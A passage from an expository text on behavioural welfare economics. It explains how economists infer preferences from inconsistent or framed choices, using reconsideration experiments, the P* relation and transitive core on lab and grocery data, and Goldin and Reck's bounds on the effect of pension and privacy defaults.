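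In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried this with 596 students, who chose among hypothetical retirement investments presented in seven frames. For example, one frame showed a gamble as a sequence of chances, and another showed it with those chances multiplied into a single set of probabilities. The researchers then showed students pairs of their conflicting choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both frames or different ones. Students could change one choice, both or neither.

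Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. In this group, conflicts between frames fell from 22.4 percent of possible cases at the start to 8.4 percent at the end of the second session. Circular choices within a frame fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of possible cases.

The students may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also showed them pairs of choices that already agreed. The students revised only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46.0 percent of the conflicting pairs, so the invitation to reconsider did not by itself make them switch. But students who merely wanted to look consistent would have behaved the same way, because they had nothing to correct in the pairs that already agreed.

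Some students chose differently when a screen showed a decision on its own than when it also showed, in grey, the events that could have happened earlier but had not. This kind of conflict did not decline when they reconsidered their choices. Perhaps what might have happened matters to them, in which case it belongs in the description of the option.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed a better check for pressure to be consistent. They first asked 110 participants whether they wanted certain rules to choose lotteries for them. One rule was that if you choose p from the menu {p, q, r}, you also choose p from {p, q}. Participants could also adopt the opposite of each rule, which here would choose q from {p, q}. Participants adopted the six ordinary rules about 85 percent of the time and the opposites about 10 percent of the time. They then chose among lotteries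 themselves, and those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, they saw each conflict between an adopted rule and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

In the 468 conflicts with the ordinary rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule 47 percent of the time, dropped the rule 13 percent of the time and left the conflict unresolved 37 percent of the time. In the 124 conflicts with the opposite rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule 20 percent of the time. Since the opposite rules make little sense, some people were evidently willing to follow whatever rule was on the screen.

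In a further experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule online with 500 people. Under this rule, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one you choose. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31 percent. These revisions provide no evidence that people see violations of independence as mistakes.

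Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. They found that people revised their choices reliably more often for the ordinary rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases, the rule about {p, q, r} and transitivity. They then tested the {p, q, r} rule again with 451 new participants and found the same result, but the effect was much smaller than in the original laboratory data. The average participant who had broken the rule corrected 21 percent of the violations, against 7 percent for the opposite rule.

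A choice that people decline to revise may still be a mistake. Participants were most willing to adopt the one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules that picks a lottery if it gives a better chance of exceeding any given sum. Yet 85 percent of those who adopted it broke it at least once, and when they saw the conflict they changed their choices only 29 percent of the time. It is hard to believe that people who kept their choices wanted worse chances. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people often can't see the violation when a rule requires them to combine probabilities. So there is some reason to exclude a choice that someone revises, but little reason to keep one just because they didn't revise it.

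If people still violate an axiom after it is explained to them, that is stronger evidence that they mean what they choose, though the explanation can also put pressure on them. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people still violated independence after hearing the arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that both this approach and Nielsen and Rehbeck's involve some "education" or "preaching".

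### Two defensible exclusions

These tests are least helpful when either of two frames could reasonably be the right one. The person who takes y on Thursday and x on Friday is an example. The β model of present bias described earlier produces this pattern if β is, say, 0.8 and we ignore δ. On Thursday both benefits are in the future, so she compares 80 with 88 and takes y. On Friday she compares 100 with 88 and takes x.

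Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for excluding each choice. On Thursday she decides when the reward is too distant to trigger a lapse of self-control, which favours excluding Friday's choice and leaves y P* x. But people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is at hand, and think about it too abstractly beforehand, which favours excluding Thursday's choice and leaves x P* y. Two analysts could therefore report opposite rankings from the same behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices alone can't settle the dispute. They admit both, so P* ranks neither option above the other.

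A test of understanding would not settle it either, because on Friday she may know exactly what she would receive on Saturday and still want the smaller benefit immediately. Enke and colleagues (2025) conclude that this kind of impatience in experiments with money is a mistake, partly because it is associated with low confidence. But Bernheim and colleagues' findings about what people mean by low confidence weaken that inference. We also can't simply ask her to reconsider, because her answer on Thursday might differ from her answer on Friday.

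### Does exclusion require an error-free self?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that corrections of this kind bring back a hypothetical self who never makes errors. The analyst removes the choices he attributes to error and treats the rest as the preferences of a rational person hidden inside the real one. But the preferences that remain may still depend on the frame. Someone might feel like eating whichever cake is at the front of the counter, even though she knows what is in each cake and makes no mistake in reasoning. More information or more careful thought might leave her just as responsive to the display.

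Benjamin and colleagues openly rely on something like an idealised self. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors of thought, though they recognise that a partial step towards ideal conditions may not be an improvement. To support their approach, they cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argues that economists can usefully attribute an underlying preference to somebody without claiming that it exists in her head. The attributed preference is an account of what matters most to her, which she can accept or dispute. Hausman adds that such an account is of little use unless we can learn something about it from behaviour, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to do this.

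Excluding only misunderstood choices requires much less. If a vegetarian orders a soup without knowing that it contains meat, her order is poor evidence that she wants that soup. We can see this without knowing what she would have ordered instead, or whether she has a complete ranking of the menu. An analyst who follows this rule would admit both displays of the cakes and leave the cakes unranked. Bernheim and colleagues' test of understanding can be applied without knowing the person's objectives, but their definition of an improvable choice depends on those objectives because it refers to a planner who knows them fully.

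Naik and Reck assume that there is a true ranking, but not that anyone knows which frame reveals it. They accept that work treating the true ranking as known is hard to defend if people construct their preferences at the moment of choice, as many psychologists believe. They argue that leaving the right frame unknown makes it possible to study why analysts disagree about it. But their approach still assumes that one of the frames is right. For the person who wants whichever cake is at the front, one arrangement of the counter would have to show what she really prefers, and neither may do so.

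## How much does the surviving ranking leave undecided in real data?

A single frame that contradicts all the others can leave P* empty, as the ranking dcba did in the four-option example. Rubinstein and Salant, among others, have argued that P* could therefore rank very few pairs of options in practice. Bouacida and Martin (2021) tested this in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* by computing P* for people whose choices had already been recorded, some in a laboratory and some in American grocery shops.

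### Payment plans and grocery baskets

The laboratory data come from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 Italian students chose how to receive €48 in instalments over nine months. For example, one plan paid €16 after three months and €32 after nine, and another paid the same sums in the opposite order. There were four plans with two instalments and four with three. Within each set of four, each student chose from every menu of two or more plans, for 11 menus per set and 22 in all.

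The field data come from 1,193 Americans who lived alone and scanned their groceries for the market research firm Nielsen from 2004 to 2013. Bouacida and Martin combined each person's purchases in a month into one basket, described by the quantities of six kinds of goods, such as dairy products and frozen food. Each person's options are the 120 baskets she bought over the ten years. Each month's menu contains the baskets she could have bought at that month's prices with the money she spent that month.

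If a person takes x when y is available, she reveals a preference for x over y, written x P y. When these revealed preferences form a cycle, no single ranking fits her choices. Such cycles appeared in the choices of 54 students (53 percent) and all the shoppers. Bouacida and Martin measured precision only for these people, because P* is complete for a student whose choices fit one ranking.

They admitted every recorded choice as evidence, but had to adjust the definition of P* because the grocery data do not cover every menu. Under the adjusted definition, x ranks above y only if the shopper never takes y when x is available and takes x at least once when y is available. Without the second condition, two baskets that she never chose when both were available would each rank above the other. With it, a new observation can add a comparison as well as remove one.

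### The transitive core

Bouacida and Martin also computed a second cautious relation, which Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, derived from six requirements on how to infer a true ranking from inconsistent choices. One requirement is that a revealed preference survives if it belongs to no cycle. As Bouacida and Martin apply it, the transitive core puts x above y if x P y and, for every option z,

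z P x implies z P y, and y P z implies x P z.

The transitive core ranks x above y only if any option z that she takes over x she also takes over y, and any z that she rejects for y she also rejects for x. It never ranks two options if she has chosen each over the other. If both x P y and y P x held, the first condition with z = y would require y P y, which is impossible. Every comparison in the transitive core is therefore also in P*.

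The converse fails in the earlier example with four menus, where she takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. P* contains a over b and b over c, but the transitive core contains neither. a over b fails the first condition because she takes c over a but never takes c over b. b over c fails the second because she takes c over a but never takes b over a.

Nishimura starts from a relation that allows ties, and treats conflicting answers to the same question as a tie. If we treat the conflict between a and c as a tie, his rule ranks a above c, the one comparison that P* omits, and leaves the other two pairs unranked. His theorem assumes that every pair has been compared, and he shows that no rule can meet all six requirements if some comparisons are missing.

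P* and the transitive core agree when the data are complete and frames are the only source of inconsistency. Suppose she follows one strict ranking under each frame, and the analyst sees every menu under every frame. If she ranks x above y under every frame, then she also ranks z above y under any frame where she ranks z above x, and x above z under any frame where she ranks y above z. So every comparison in P* meets both conditions for the transitive core.

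### The results

To measure precision, Bouacida and Martin used an index devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, which rewards a theory for correct predictions and penalises it for vague ones. For each menu, they counted the options that the relation allows her to choose, those that no other available option beats. Neither relation ever rules out a choice used to construct it, so the index for a menu is simply

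1 − (options allowed ÷ options in the menu).

A menu of three scores 0.67 if one option remains, 0.33 if two remain and 0 if all three do. Even a complete ranking scores below 1, and the highest possible average depends on menu sizes.

| People with inconsistent choices | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 54 | 1,193 |
| Comparisons in P* | 9.6 of 12 | 7,082 of 7,140 |
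| Comparisons in the transitive core | 9.1 of 12 | 7,033 of 7,140 |
| Selten's index, P* | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Selten's index, transitive core | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Selten's index, complete ranking | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Options allowed per menu, P* | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options allowed per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |

On average, P* therefore leaves a fifth of the comparisons undecided for the inconsistent students and less than one percent for the shoppers. It leaves only one comparison undecided for about half of the 54 students, but it decides half of the comparisons or fewer for 9 percent of the students.

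### Where comparisons go missing

The number of comparisons in P* depends mainly on direct conflicts, in which a person chooses x from one menu and y from another, though both menus contain x and y. When every menu is observed, each pair in direct conflict removes exactly one comparison from P*. The inconsistent students averaged 2.4 such pairs, so on average 9.6 of their 12 comparisons remain.

The precision lost when a comparison is missing depends on which options it concerns. Take four plans ranked w, x, y, z from best to worst. If w and x are no longer ranked against each other, two options remain instead of one in each of the four menus that contain both, and the average index over the 11 menus falls by 0.13. If y and z are no longer ranked against each other, the index falls by less than 0.05, because only the menu {y, z} is affected. Every other menu that contains both also contains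 something better. Losing both x over z and y over z would still lower the index slightly less than losing w over x.

These factors explain 99 percent of the variation in the precision of P* among the inconsistent students. For the shoppers, Bouacida and Martin also had to account for pairs of baskets that were never compared, and they explained 65 percent of the variation. Their averages imply that about half of a shopper's 58 missing comparisons are direct conflicts, and that in the other half she never bought either basket when she could have afforded the other.

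### Too few chances to disagree

Much of the grocery result's apparent strength over the laboratory result comes from how budgets work. Suppose prices stay the same and a shopper spends $300 in March and $200 in June. She could have bought June's basket in March, but not March's basket in June. If she bought each basket only once, P* ranks March's basket above June's, whatever they contain. A direct conflict requires each month's basket to be affordable in the other month.

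Bouacida and Martin simulated shoppers who faced the same prices and spent the same amounts as real shoppers but filled their baskets at random. On average, P* was 97.9 percent complete for the simulated shoppers and 99.2 percent complete for the real ones, and Selten's index was 0.94 for the simulated shoppers and 0.95 for the real ones. So a nearly complete P* in the grocery data is poor evidence that people have nearly consistent preferences. The laboratory data are more informative. For about 94 percent of simulated students who chose at random, P* contained at most half of the comparisons. The simulated students' average index was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the real students with inconsistent choices.

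P* contained a cycle for 19 percent of the real shoppers and 73 percent of the simulated random ones. Cycles are possible because the grocery data lack the larger menus that would rule them out. The transitive core had no cycles for any shopper, although this isn't guaranteed when comparisons are missing.

Bouacida and Martin also left out one randomly chosen month, recomputed P* from the rest and checked whether it allowed the basket the shopper bought in the missing month. It did so only 69 percent of the time. In the other cases, P* ranked another affordable basket above the one she bought, so putting the month back would remove at least one comparison. For the payment plans, the same test succeeded 91 percent of the time. Leaving out four of the 11 menus in each set also made the students look more consistent, lowering the share whose choices formed a cycle from 53 to 40 percent.

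Suppose somebody chooses x over y 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. If we observe two choices, they will be the same 68 percent of the time, and P* will then rank the pair. If we observe ten, they will all be the same only 11 percent of the time. An analyst who collects more data on this person will therefore usually end up with no comparison between x and y, even though she clearly favours x. Caliari (2023), in *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference*, objects that existing criteria either need assumptions about how people choose or become coarser as the data set grows. He proposes that criteria should use the extra information instead. In his experiment, criteria that did so matched the preferences people later reported significantly better than criteria that did not.

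### What stronger framing would do

Neither data set includes deliberate changes of frame. The students faced different menus of payment plans, and the shoppers faced different prices and budgets. Bouacida and Martin reply that frames probably affected choices anyway, since students may favour whatever is at the top of a list and shoppers may buy more when they are hungry or like the packaging. But a frame that always favours the same option, such as one brand's attractive packaging, creates no conflicting choices and so does not make P* less precise.

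They also acknowledge that precision could be lower where framing is more actively manipulated, and the pension data suggest that it would be. Those data involve only one comparison, so P* is empty for every employee who reverses with the default (at least 36.8 percent) and complete for at most 63.2 percent of the workforce. The corresponding average for all 102 students, including the consistent ones, is about 89 percent. With more options, P* could still be empty for someone who always accepts the default. This happens if, for every pair of options, each is the default in some menu that contains the other.

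P* can be empty even when people lose little or nothing by choosing wrongly. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease, and their choices changed greatly when the wording stressed deaths instead of lives saved. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that this does not show how much anyone would lose by choosing the wrong programme. Somebody who cares only about the average number of survivors would lose nothing, because that number is the same for both programmes.

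Some of the conflicts among payment plans may be harmless for the same reason, since the students had to name one plan even if they liked two equally. Bouacida separately let people choose several options at once and found that indifference was widespread. Other gaps may reflect real indecision. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) found that flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain people's choices under uncertainty. They interpret this as evidence that people were unable to rank the options.

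### Fewer comparisons with a model

Some popular models of how people choose settle far fewer comparisons than P*. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, studied models in which a person first narrows the menu to a shortlist and then takes the best option on it. They applied four such models to an experiment with ten options, and counted a comparison as settled only if it held in every ranking the model allowed. Ordinary revealed preference settled 28 of the 45 comparisons on average, while the best of the four models settled about one.

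The models settle so few comparisons because they allow a person to have a shortlist of one option. If she shortlisted only the option she took, her choice doesn't reveal how she ranks it against the rest. When someone's choices fit a single ranking perfectly, these models reveal none of her preferences. Freer and Nosratabadi then assumed that she always considers at least two options, and the share of comparisons settled rose to about 20 percent. That is roughly a third of the share that ordinary revealed preference settles. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) reports the same proportion for a similar change to one of the models.

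Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, searched for every explanation that models of bounded rationality could give of riskless choices among four or five options in the laboratory. Most participants' choices fitted a single ranking. For the others, models of limited attention explained more people's choices than shortlisting models did, but often allowed thousands of explanations with four options and hundreds of thousands with five. Akgün and Gerasimou then kept only the explanations closest to ordinary rational choice, such as those in which the participant notices as much of the menu as possible, but several usually remained.

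They also analyse the four choices from which P* infers a over b and b over c. One model of limited attention assumes that removing an option the chooser hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. She takes a from the full menu but c once b is removed, so she must have noticed b in the full menu and preferred a to it. All 11 explanations of her choices under this model rank a above b, but the position of c varies. Another model assumes that large menus overwhelm people, so that anything she notices in a large menu she also notices in a smaller one. She noticed a in the full menu, so she also noticed it in {a, c}, where she took c. All 6 explanations under this model rank c above a, which excludes abc, the only ranking that respects both comparisons in P*.

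## What can be learned when each person is seen under only one frame?

Bouacida and Martin could compute P* because they had many choices by each person. The American insurance firm's pension records contain only one choice per employee, so P* can't be computed for any single employee, but the records still contain information about the workforce as a whole. Goldin (2016), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, suggested starting from the difference between people who respond to a nudge, such as a default, and people who do not. He and Reck then showed that this turns framing into a missing data problem, which econometricians already knew.

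### A survey with missing answers

Suppose a town asks its 1,000 residents whether they favour a new bus route, and 800 reply. Of those, 480 say yes. If all 200 who didn't reply oppose the route, 48 percent of residents favour it. If all 200 favour it, the figure is 68 percent. Without an assumption about the people who didn't reply, we can't rule out any figure from 48 to 68 percent.

This is Manski's worst-case bound. Let r be the share of people who reply, a the share of yes answers among them, and m the unknown share among the rest who would have said yes. Then

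share in favour = a × r + m × (1 − r).

We know only that m lies between 0 and 1, so the share in favour lies between a × r and a × r + (1 − r). Here a is 0.6 and r is 0.8, so the bounds are 0.48 and 0.68. The width of the interval is 1 − r, the fraction of answers that are missing.

Someone who reports that 60 percent of residents favour the route is assuming that m equals a, meaning that people who didn't reply think like those who did. This may be true, but nobody can confirm it from the replies. If people who drive everywhere are less likely to fill in a survey about buses, 60 percent is too high.

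### Swayed choices as missing answers

Goldin and Reck consider two options and two frames, each labelled 0 and 1, where frame 1 pushes people towards option 1. Y_i(0) and Y_i(1) are the options that person i would choose under each frame, and T_i is the option she really prefers. D_i is the frame she faces, and Y_i is the choice she makes under it. The analyst sees only D_i and Y_i. C_i is 1 if person i is a consistent chooser, meaning that Y_i(0) and Y_i(1) are the same, and 0 if they differ.

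Consistent choosers are like residents who replied to a town's survey, and people whom the frame would sway are like those who didn't, because their choices don't reveal what they prefer. The town knows who failed to reply, but the analyst sees each person under only one frame and so can't tell whom the frame would have swayed. Goldin and Reck address this problem by making four assumptions.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
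|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | T_i does not depend on D_i | The frame doesn't change which option she prefers |
| Frame exogeneity | (Y_i(0), Y_i(1)) is independent of D_i | The people who meet each frame are alike in how they would choose |
| Consistency principle | C_i = 1 implies Y_i = T_i | Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers it |
| Frame monotonicity | Y_i(1) ≥ Y_i(0) for every i | If the frame sways her, it sways her in the direction it pushes |

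Frame separability only restates the definition of a frame. Frame exogeneity holds if a researcher assigns people to frames at random. Framing effects contradict the ordinary revealed preference assumption that every choice reveals what a person prefers, so Goldin and Reck's consistency principle assumes this only of choices that the frame would not have changed.

### From two percentages to an interval

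Their example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40 percent of customers agree under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out. Agreeing is option 1, and opt-out is frame 1.

The 40 percent who agree under opt-in do so against the default. By monotonicity, they would also agree under opt-out. The 35 percent who refuse under opt-out also go against the default, so they would refuse under opt-in too. Exogeneity allows us to combine the two figures as if they described the same customers. That leaves 25 percent who would follow the default either way. So 75 percent are consistent choosers, and by the consistency principle 40 out of every 75 of them, about 53 percent, prefer to agree. If p0 and p1 are the shares who choose option 1 under the two frames, the general formula is

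share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 = p0 ÷ (p0 + 1 − p1).

Manski's bound then gives an interval for the share of all customers who prefer to agree. The preferences of the 25 percent who follow the default are missing. If none of them prefers to agree, the share is 40 percent, and if all of them do, it is 65 percent. These are the two observed percentages.

Some people think that anyone a default can sway has no real preference on the matter. On this view, the analysis is complete at 53 percent because there are no missing preferences to bound. Goldin and Reck point out that this view could matter for a referendum. Suppose the wording of the question sways 30 percent of voters, and 70 percent of the others support the proposal. If half the ballots use each wording, the swayed voters split evenly and total support is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 percent. The proposal would fail if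 it needed a two-thirds majority, even though 70 percent of the voters with a settled opinion support it.

### People who react against a default

Monotonicity rules out anybody who would agree only when agreeing is not the default, but such people may exist. Collins (2015), in *The death of defaults?*, recalls a talk in which Benartzi described online experiments where people went out of their way to untick boxes that were already ticked. The report is second-hand and gives no figures, but the reaction is easy to imagine in someone who distrusts the company.

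Let q be the percentage of customers who would defy the default in this way. The two observed figures are then compatible with the following mix:

| Type of customer | Opt-in | Opt-out | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | agrees | agrees | 40 − q |
| Never agrees | refuses | refuses | 35 − q |
| Follows the default | refuses | agrees | 25 + q |
| Defies the default | agrees | refuses | q |

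No percentage can be negative, so q can be at most 35. When q is 35, 5 percent of customers always agree, nobody always refuses, and the preferences of the other 95 percent are missing. The population share can therefore lie anywhere from 0.05 to 1. In general, without monotonicity, it lies between max(0, p0 + p1 − 1) and min(1, p0 + p1).

The estimate for consistent choosers remains more informative. The calculation that gave 53 percent counts the defiers as consistent choosers, half preferring to agree and half preferring to refuse, which pulls the estimate towards 50 percent. So the true share among consistent choosers must be at least 53 percent, and could be as high as 100 percent.

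A few defiers widen the population interval by only a limited amount. Each percentage point of defiers moves each end outwards by one point, so an analyst who assumes that at most 5 percent of customers defy the default can still report an interval from 35 to 70 percent.

Without monotonicity, most people may prefer an option that only a minority chooses under each frame. Suppose 30 percent agree under opt-in and 45 percent under opt-out. These figures fit a population in which 10 percent always agree, 35 percent never agree, 35 percent follow the default and 20 percent defy it. If all the followers and defiers prefer to agree, then 65 percent of the population does. But the followers agree only under opt-out and the defiers only under opt-in, so the 65 percent never all agree under the same frame. Monotonicity rules this out, because the share who prefer to agree must then lie between 30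 and 45 percent.

### The pension plan

Under all four assumptions, the insurance firm's enrolment rates of 49.1 and 85.9 percent imply that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent choosers, and that 77.7 percent of those preferred to join. The estimates for the whole workforce depend on further assumptions. The figures here are from the 2018 working paper version of Goldin and Reck's 2020 article.

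| Assumptions | Swayed employees who prefer to join (%) | All employees who prefer to join (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First three only | 0 to 100 | 35.0 to 100 |
| All four | 0 to 100 | 49.1 to 85.9 |
| All four, and swayed employees want to join no more often than consistent ones | 0 to 77.7 | 49.1 to 77.7 |
| All four, and swayed employees want the same as consistent ones | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| All four, and the same holds among employees of equal pay, age, sex and race | 70.9 | 75.0 |
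| All four, and people follow the default when little is at stake | 56.1 | 69.2 |

The step from the first row to the second depends entirely on monotonicity. Goldin and Reck checked that joining was more common under opt-out in every group they could form by pay, age, sex and race. This check could have refuted monotonicity, but passing it supports monotonicity only weakly, because a group in which 40 percent follow the default and 5 percent defy it would also pass.

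### What do the swayed employees want?

The remaining rows differ in what they assume about the 36.8 percent whom the default would sway. The simplest assumption is that they want the same as everyone else, as with the 60 percent in the bus survey. Goldin and Reck tested this indirectly by applying their formula to each group of employees separately. In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers preferred to join. Employees earning more than $50,000 a year were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000, and the consistent ones among them were 41 points more likely to prefer joining.

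If this pattern also holds across individuals, swayed employees are less likely than consistent ones to want to join. That lowers the upper bound from 85.9 to 77.7 percent. The argument uses only the direction of the pattern, not its size.

An analyst can also use the size by assuming that, within each group, the swayed employees want the same as the consistent ones. In a hypothetical firm, half the staff are low-paid and half are high-paid. Among the low-paid, 30 percent join under opt-in and 80 percent under opt-out, so half are consistent and 60 percent of those prefer to join. Among the high-paid, the figures are 70 and 90 percent, so 80 percent are consistent and 87.5 percent of those prefer to join. Averaging the two groups gives an estimate of about 74 percent for the whole firm. Applying the formula to the whole firm without separating staff by pay would give 77 percent, because high-paid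 staff are overrepresented in the consistent group. At the real firm, this correction lowers the estimate from 77.7 to 75.0 percent.

The last row of the table comes from a model of why people follow defaults. Going against the default takes effort, so an employee does it only if the gain from getting the option she prefers exceeds some threshold. Those who would stick with either default are therefore the ones who care least. Suppose for simplicity that the workforce is one group, that the gain from joining follows a bell curve, with negative values for employees who are better off outside the plan, and that the threshold is the same for everyone. Then 49.1 percent of employees must have gains above the threshold, and 14.1 percent must have gains below minus the threshold. Both conditions hold only if the average gain is about 0.53 standard deviations and the threshold is about 0.55. About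 70 percent of employees then have a gain above zero. Goldin and Reck fit a separate curve to each group of employees and get 69.2 percent.

This estimate is lower because employees with little at stake are more evenly split than the rest. But it depends on the cost being the same for everybody in a group. In the *Online Appendix* (2018) to their paper, Goldin and Reck let the cost vary, and the more it varies, the closer the estimate comes to 77.7 percent. If some people find forms much harder than others do, following the default is weak evidence of how much they care. Whether 69 or 78 percent is the better estimate therefore depends on why people stick with defaults, and the two observed percentages aren't enough to determine that.

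Netspar, a pension research network, summarises Dutch experiments by Zijlstra, de Bresser and Knoef in which people for whom a default might be unsuitable chose it just as often as others. If these people also had the most reason to reject the default, this is some evidence against the idea that those with the most at stake opt out. It would fit better with the idea that some people follow defaults whatever the stakes.

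Even the direction of the pattern may differ between defaults. De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, ran a randomised survey experiment in the Netherlands, where pensions are mandatory and generous. Respondents could keep their contributions unchanged, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had an effect of the same size. Without such a default, fewer than 10 percent chose either option, according to an earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019).

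The two defaults swayed different people. The suspension default most affected people with low incomes and high pension entitlements. The doubling default most affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people. Patient people plausibly want to save more, so some of those swayed by the doubling default may have wanted what it offered more than the average person did. This is the opposite of the pattern at the American firm. Matching people by pay, age, sex and race would not have corrected for it, because those records don't show who is patient or impulsive. The same person can also be a consistent chooser with respect to one default and not another, so an estimate of what consistent choosers want in one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

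### Making more people consistent

Researchers can learn more directly what swayed people want by changing the situation so that fewer of them are swayed. Goldin and Reck use the term decision-quality instrument for anything that changes how easily a frame sways people without changing what they prefer. For example, a company could simplify the form for leaving the default. Researchers could instead make people memorise a ten-digit number before they choose, which should make them rely more on the default. The analyst must assign people to the two conditions at random, or as good as randomly, and assume that the helpful condition makes nobody less consistent.

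In the privacy example, suppose the company tries both a complicated form and a simple one:

| | Complicated form | Simple form |
|---|---|---|
| Agree under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Agree under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer to agree, as a share of all customers | 40% | 45% |

The simple form adds 20 percent of customers to the consistent group, and 5 percent of customers to those in it who prefer to agree. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to agree, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent all along. In general, the share is

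(rise in p0) ÷ (rise in the share of consistent choosers).

The simple form also narrows the interval for the whole population. Applying the bound to the second column gives 45 to 50 percent, instead of 40 to 65, so at most half of customers want to agree. To get a single figure, the analyst has to guess what the remaining 5 percent prefer. The share of consistent choosers who prefer to agree falls from 53.3 to 47.4 percent as the consistent group grows from 75 to 95 percent of customers. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 46 percent when everyone was consistent.

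These calculations ignore sampling error, which can be large. With 1,000 customers in each of the four combinations of form and default, Goldin and Reck's formula gives the 25 percent figure a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 42 percent. If the simple form changed the behaviour of fewer people, the estimate would be less precise and could be badly biased.

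The pension data contain no such instrument. Goldin and Reck suggest that a firm could offer randomly chosen employees a simpler sign-up process or financial counselling. The simpler process seems safer, because a counsellor might change what employees want as well as how carefully they choose.

The strength of the frame can also serve as an instrument. Suppose the four percentages in the privacy example came from four versions of one form, and that 40, 45, 50 and 65 percent agree as the versions go from a strong push against agreeing to a strong push towards it. An analyst who trusts only people who would choose the same option under all four versions gets an interval from 40 to 65 percent. If the analyst also trusts people who are consistent only under the two mild versions, the interval narrows to 45 to 50 percent. Mild frames leave fewer preferences missing, but the analyst must then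 trust people whom a stronger push would have moved.

### More than two options

Many decisions, such as how much to save, involve more than two options. Goldin and Reck extend their bounds to options with a natural order, for cases where one frame pushes everyone's choices up and the other pushes them down. They assume that a person's preferred option lies between her choices under the two frames.

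Suppose employees can contribute 0, 3 or 6 percent of their pay. Under a frame that pushes them downwards, 50 percent choose 0, 30 percent choose 3 and 20 percent choose 6. Under a frame that pushes them upwards, the figures are 20, 30 and 50 percent. By the same argument as before, between 20 and 50 percent prefer 0. But the share who prefer 3 could be anything from 0 to 60 percent, even though 30 percent choose it under each frame. The 30 percent who choose 3 under the upward frame might all be people who would choose 0 under the downward one, while the 30 percent who choose 3 under the downward frame would all choose 6 under the upward one. The share who prefer 3 is then 60 percent if all of these people prefer it and zero if none of them do.

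### When the other assumptions fail

Frame exogeneity was only roughly true at the insurance firm. By Goldin and Reck's figures, 58 percent of employees who started after the switch earned less than $30,000, compared with 48 percent of those who started before. The estimates within groups correct for this difference, but the basic interval does not.

Participation under opt-in also depends on when it is measured, because an employee who takes two years to fill in the form would look swayed by the default in the first year but consistent in the third. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes what appears to be the same change of default, but reports that it raised participation from 37 to 86 percent among employees who had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. Goldin and Reck's opt-in figure of 49.1 percent may be higher because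 it includes people who had more time to sign up. With rates of 37 and 86 percent, about half of the employees are consistent choosers, 73 percent of those prefer to join, and the share of the whole workforce that prefers to join is between 37 and 86 percent.

Frame separability fails if a default changes what people want. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50 percent matching contribution would have. It also changed their attitudes to saving. If this means that they came to value saving more, the two groups no longer have the same preferences, and there is no single share for the interval to contain. But employees may instead have learned from experience that saving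 was easier than they had expected, in which case the default would have helped them discover a preference they already had.

The consistency principle fails when a bias affects people equally under both frames, as with the impatient savers who take the smaller sum whatever the default. At the insurance firm, most consistent choosers under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred to stay out of the plan. They may have been impatient, or they may have expected to leave the firm soon, which could make staying out sensible because employees who left within two years lost the employer's contributions. Goldin and Reck found a very strong correlation between how long a group stayed at the firm and how often its consistent choosers preferred to join. This supports the explanation that they expected to leave, although impatient people might also change jobs more often.

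Suppose a fifth of the 14.1 percent who always stay out do so only because they are impatient, and would be better off in the plan. Then both ends of the interval rise by 2.8 points, to 51.9 and 88.7 percent. Without any limit on such mistakes, the interval would run from 0 to 100 percent.

Researchers can rarely check these methods against the truth, but in one United States lawsuit the right choice was obvious. Rea (2017) reports that a telemarketing firm called Suntasia had charged hundreds of thousands of customers an average of $239 each for essentially worthless subscriptions. During the case, the court required the firm to let its customers cancel. Some subscriptions ended unless the customer asked to continue, and 99.8 percent of these customers let them end. Others continued unless the customer cancelled by phone or post, and only 36.4 percent did so.

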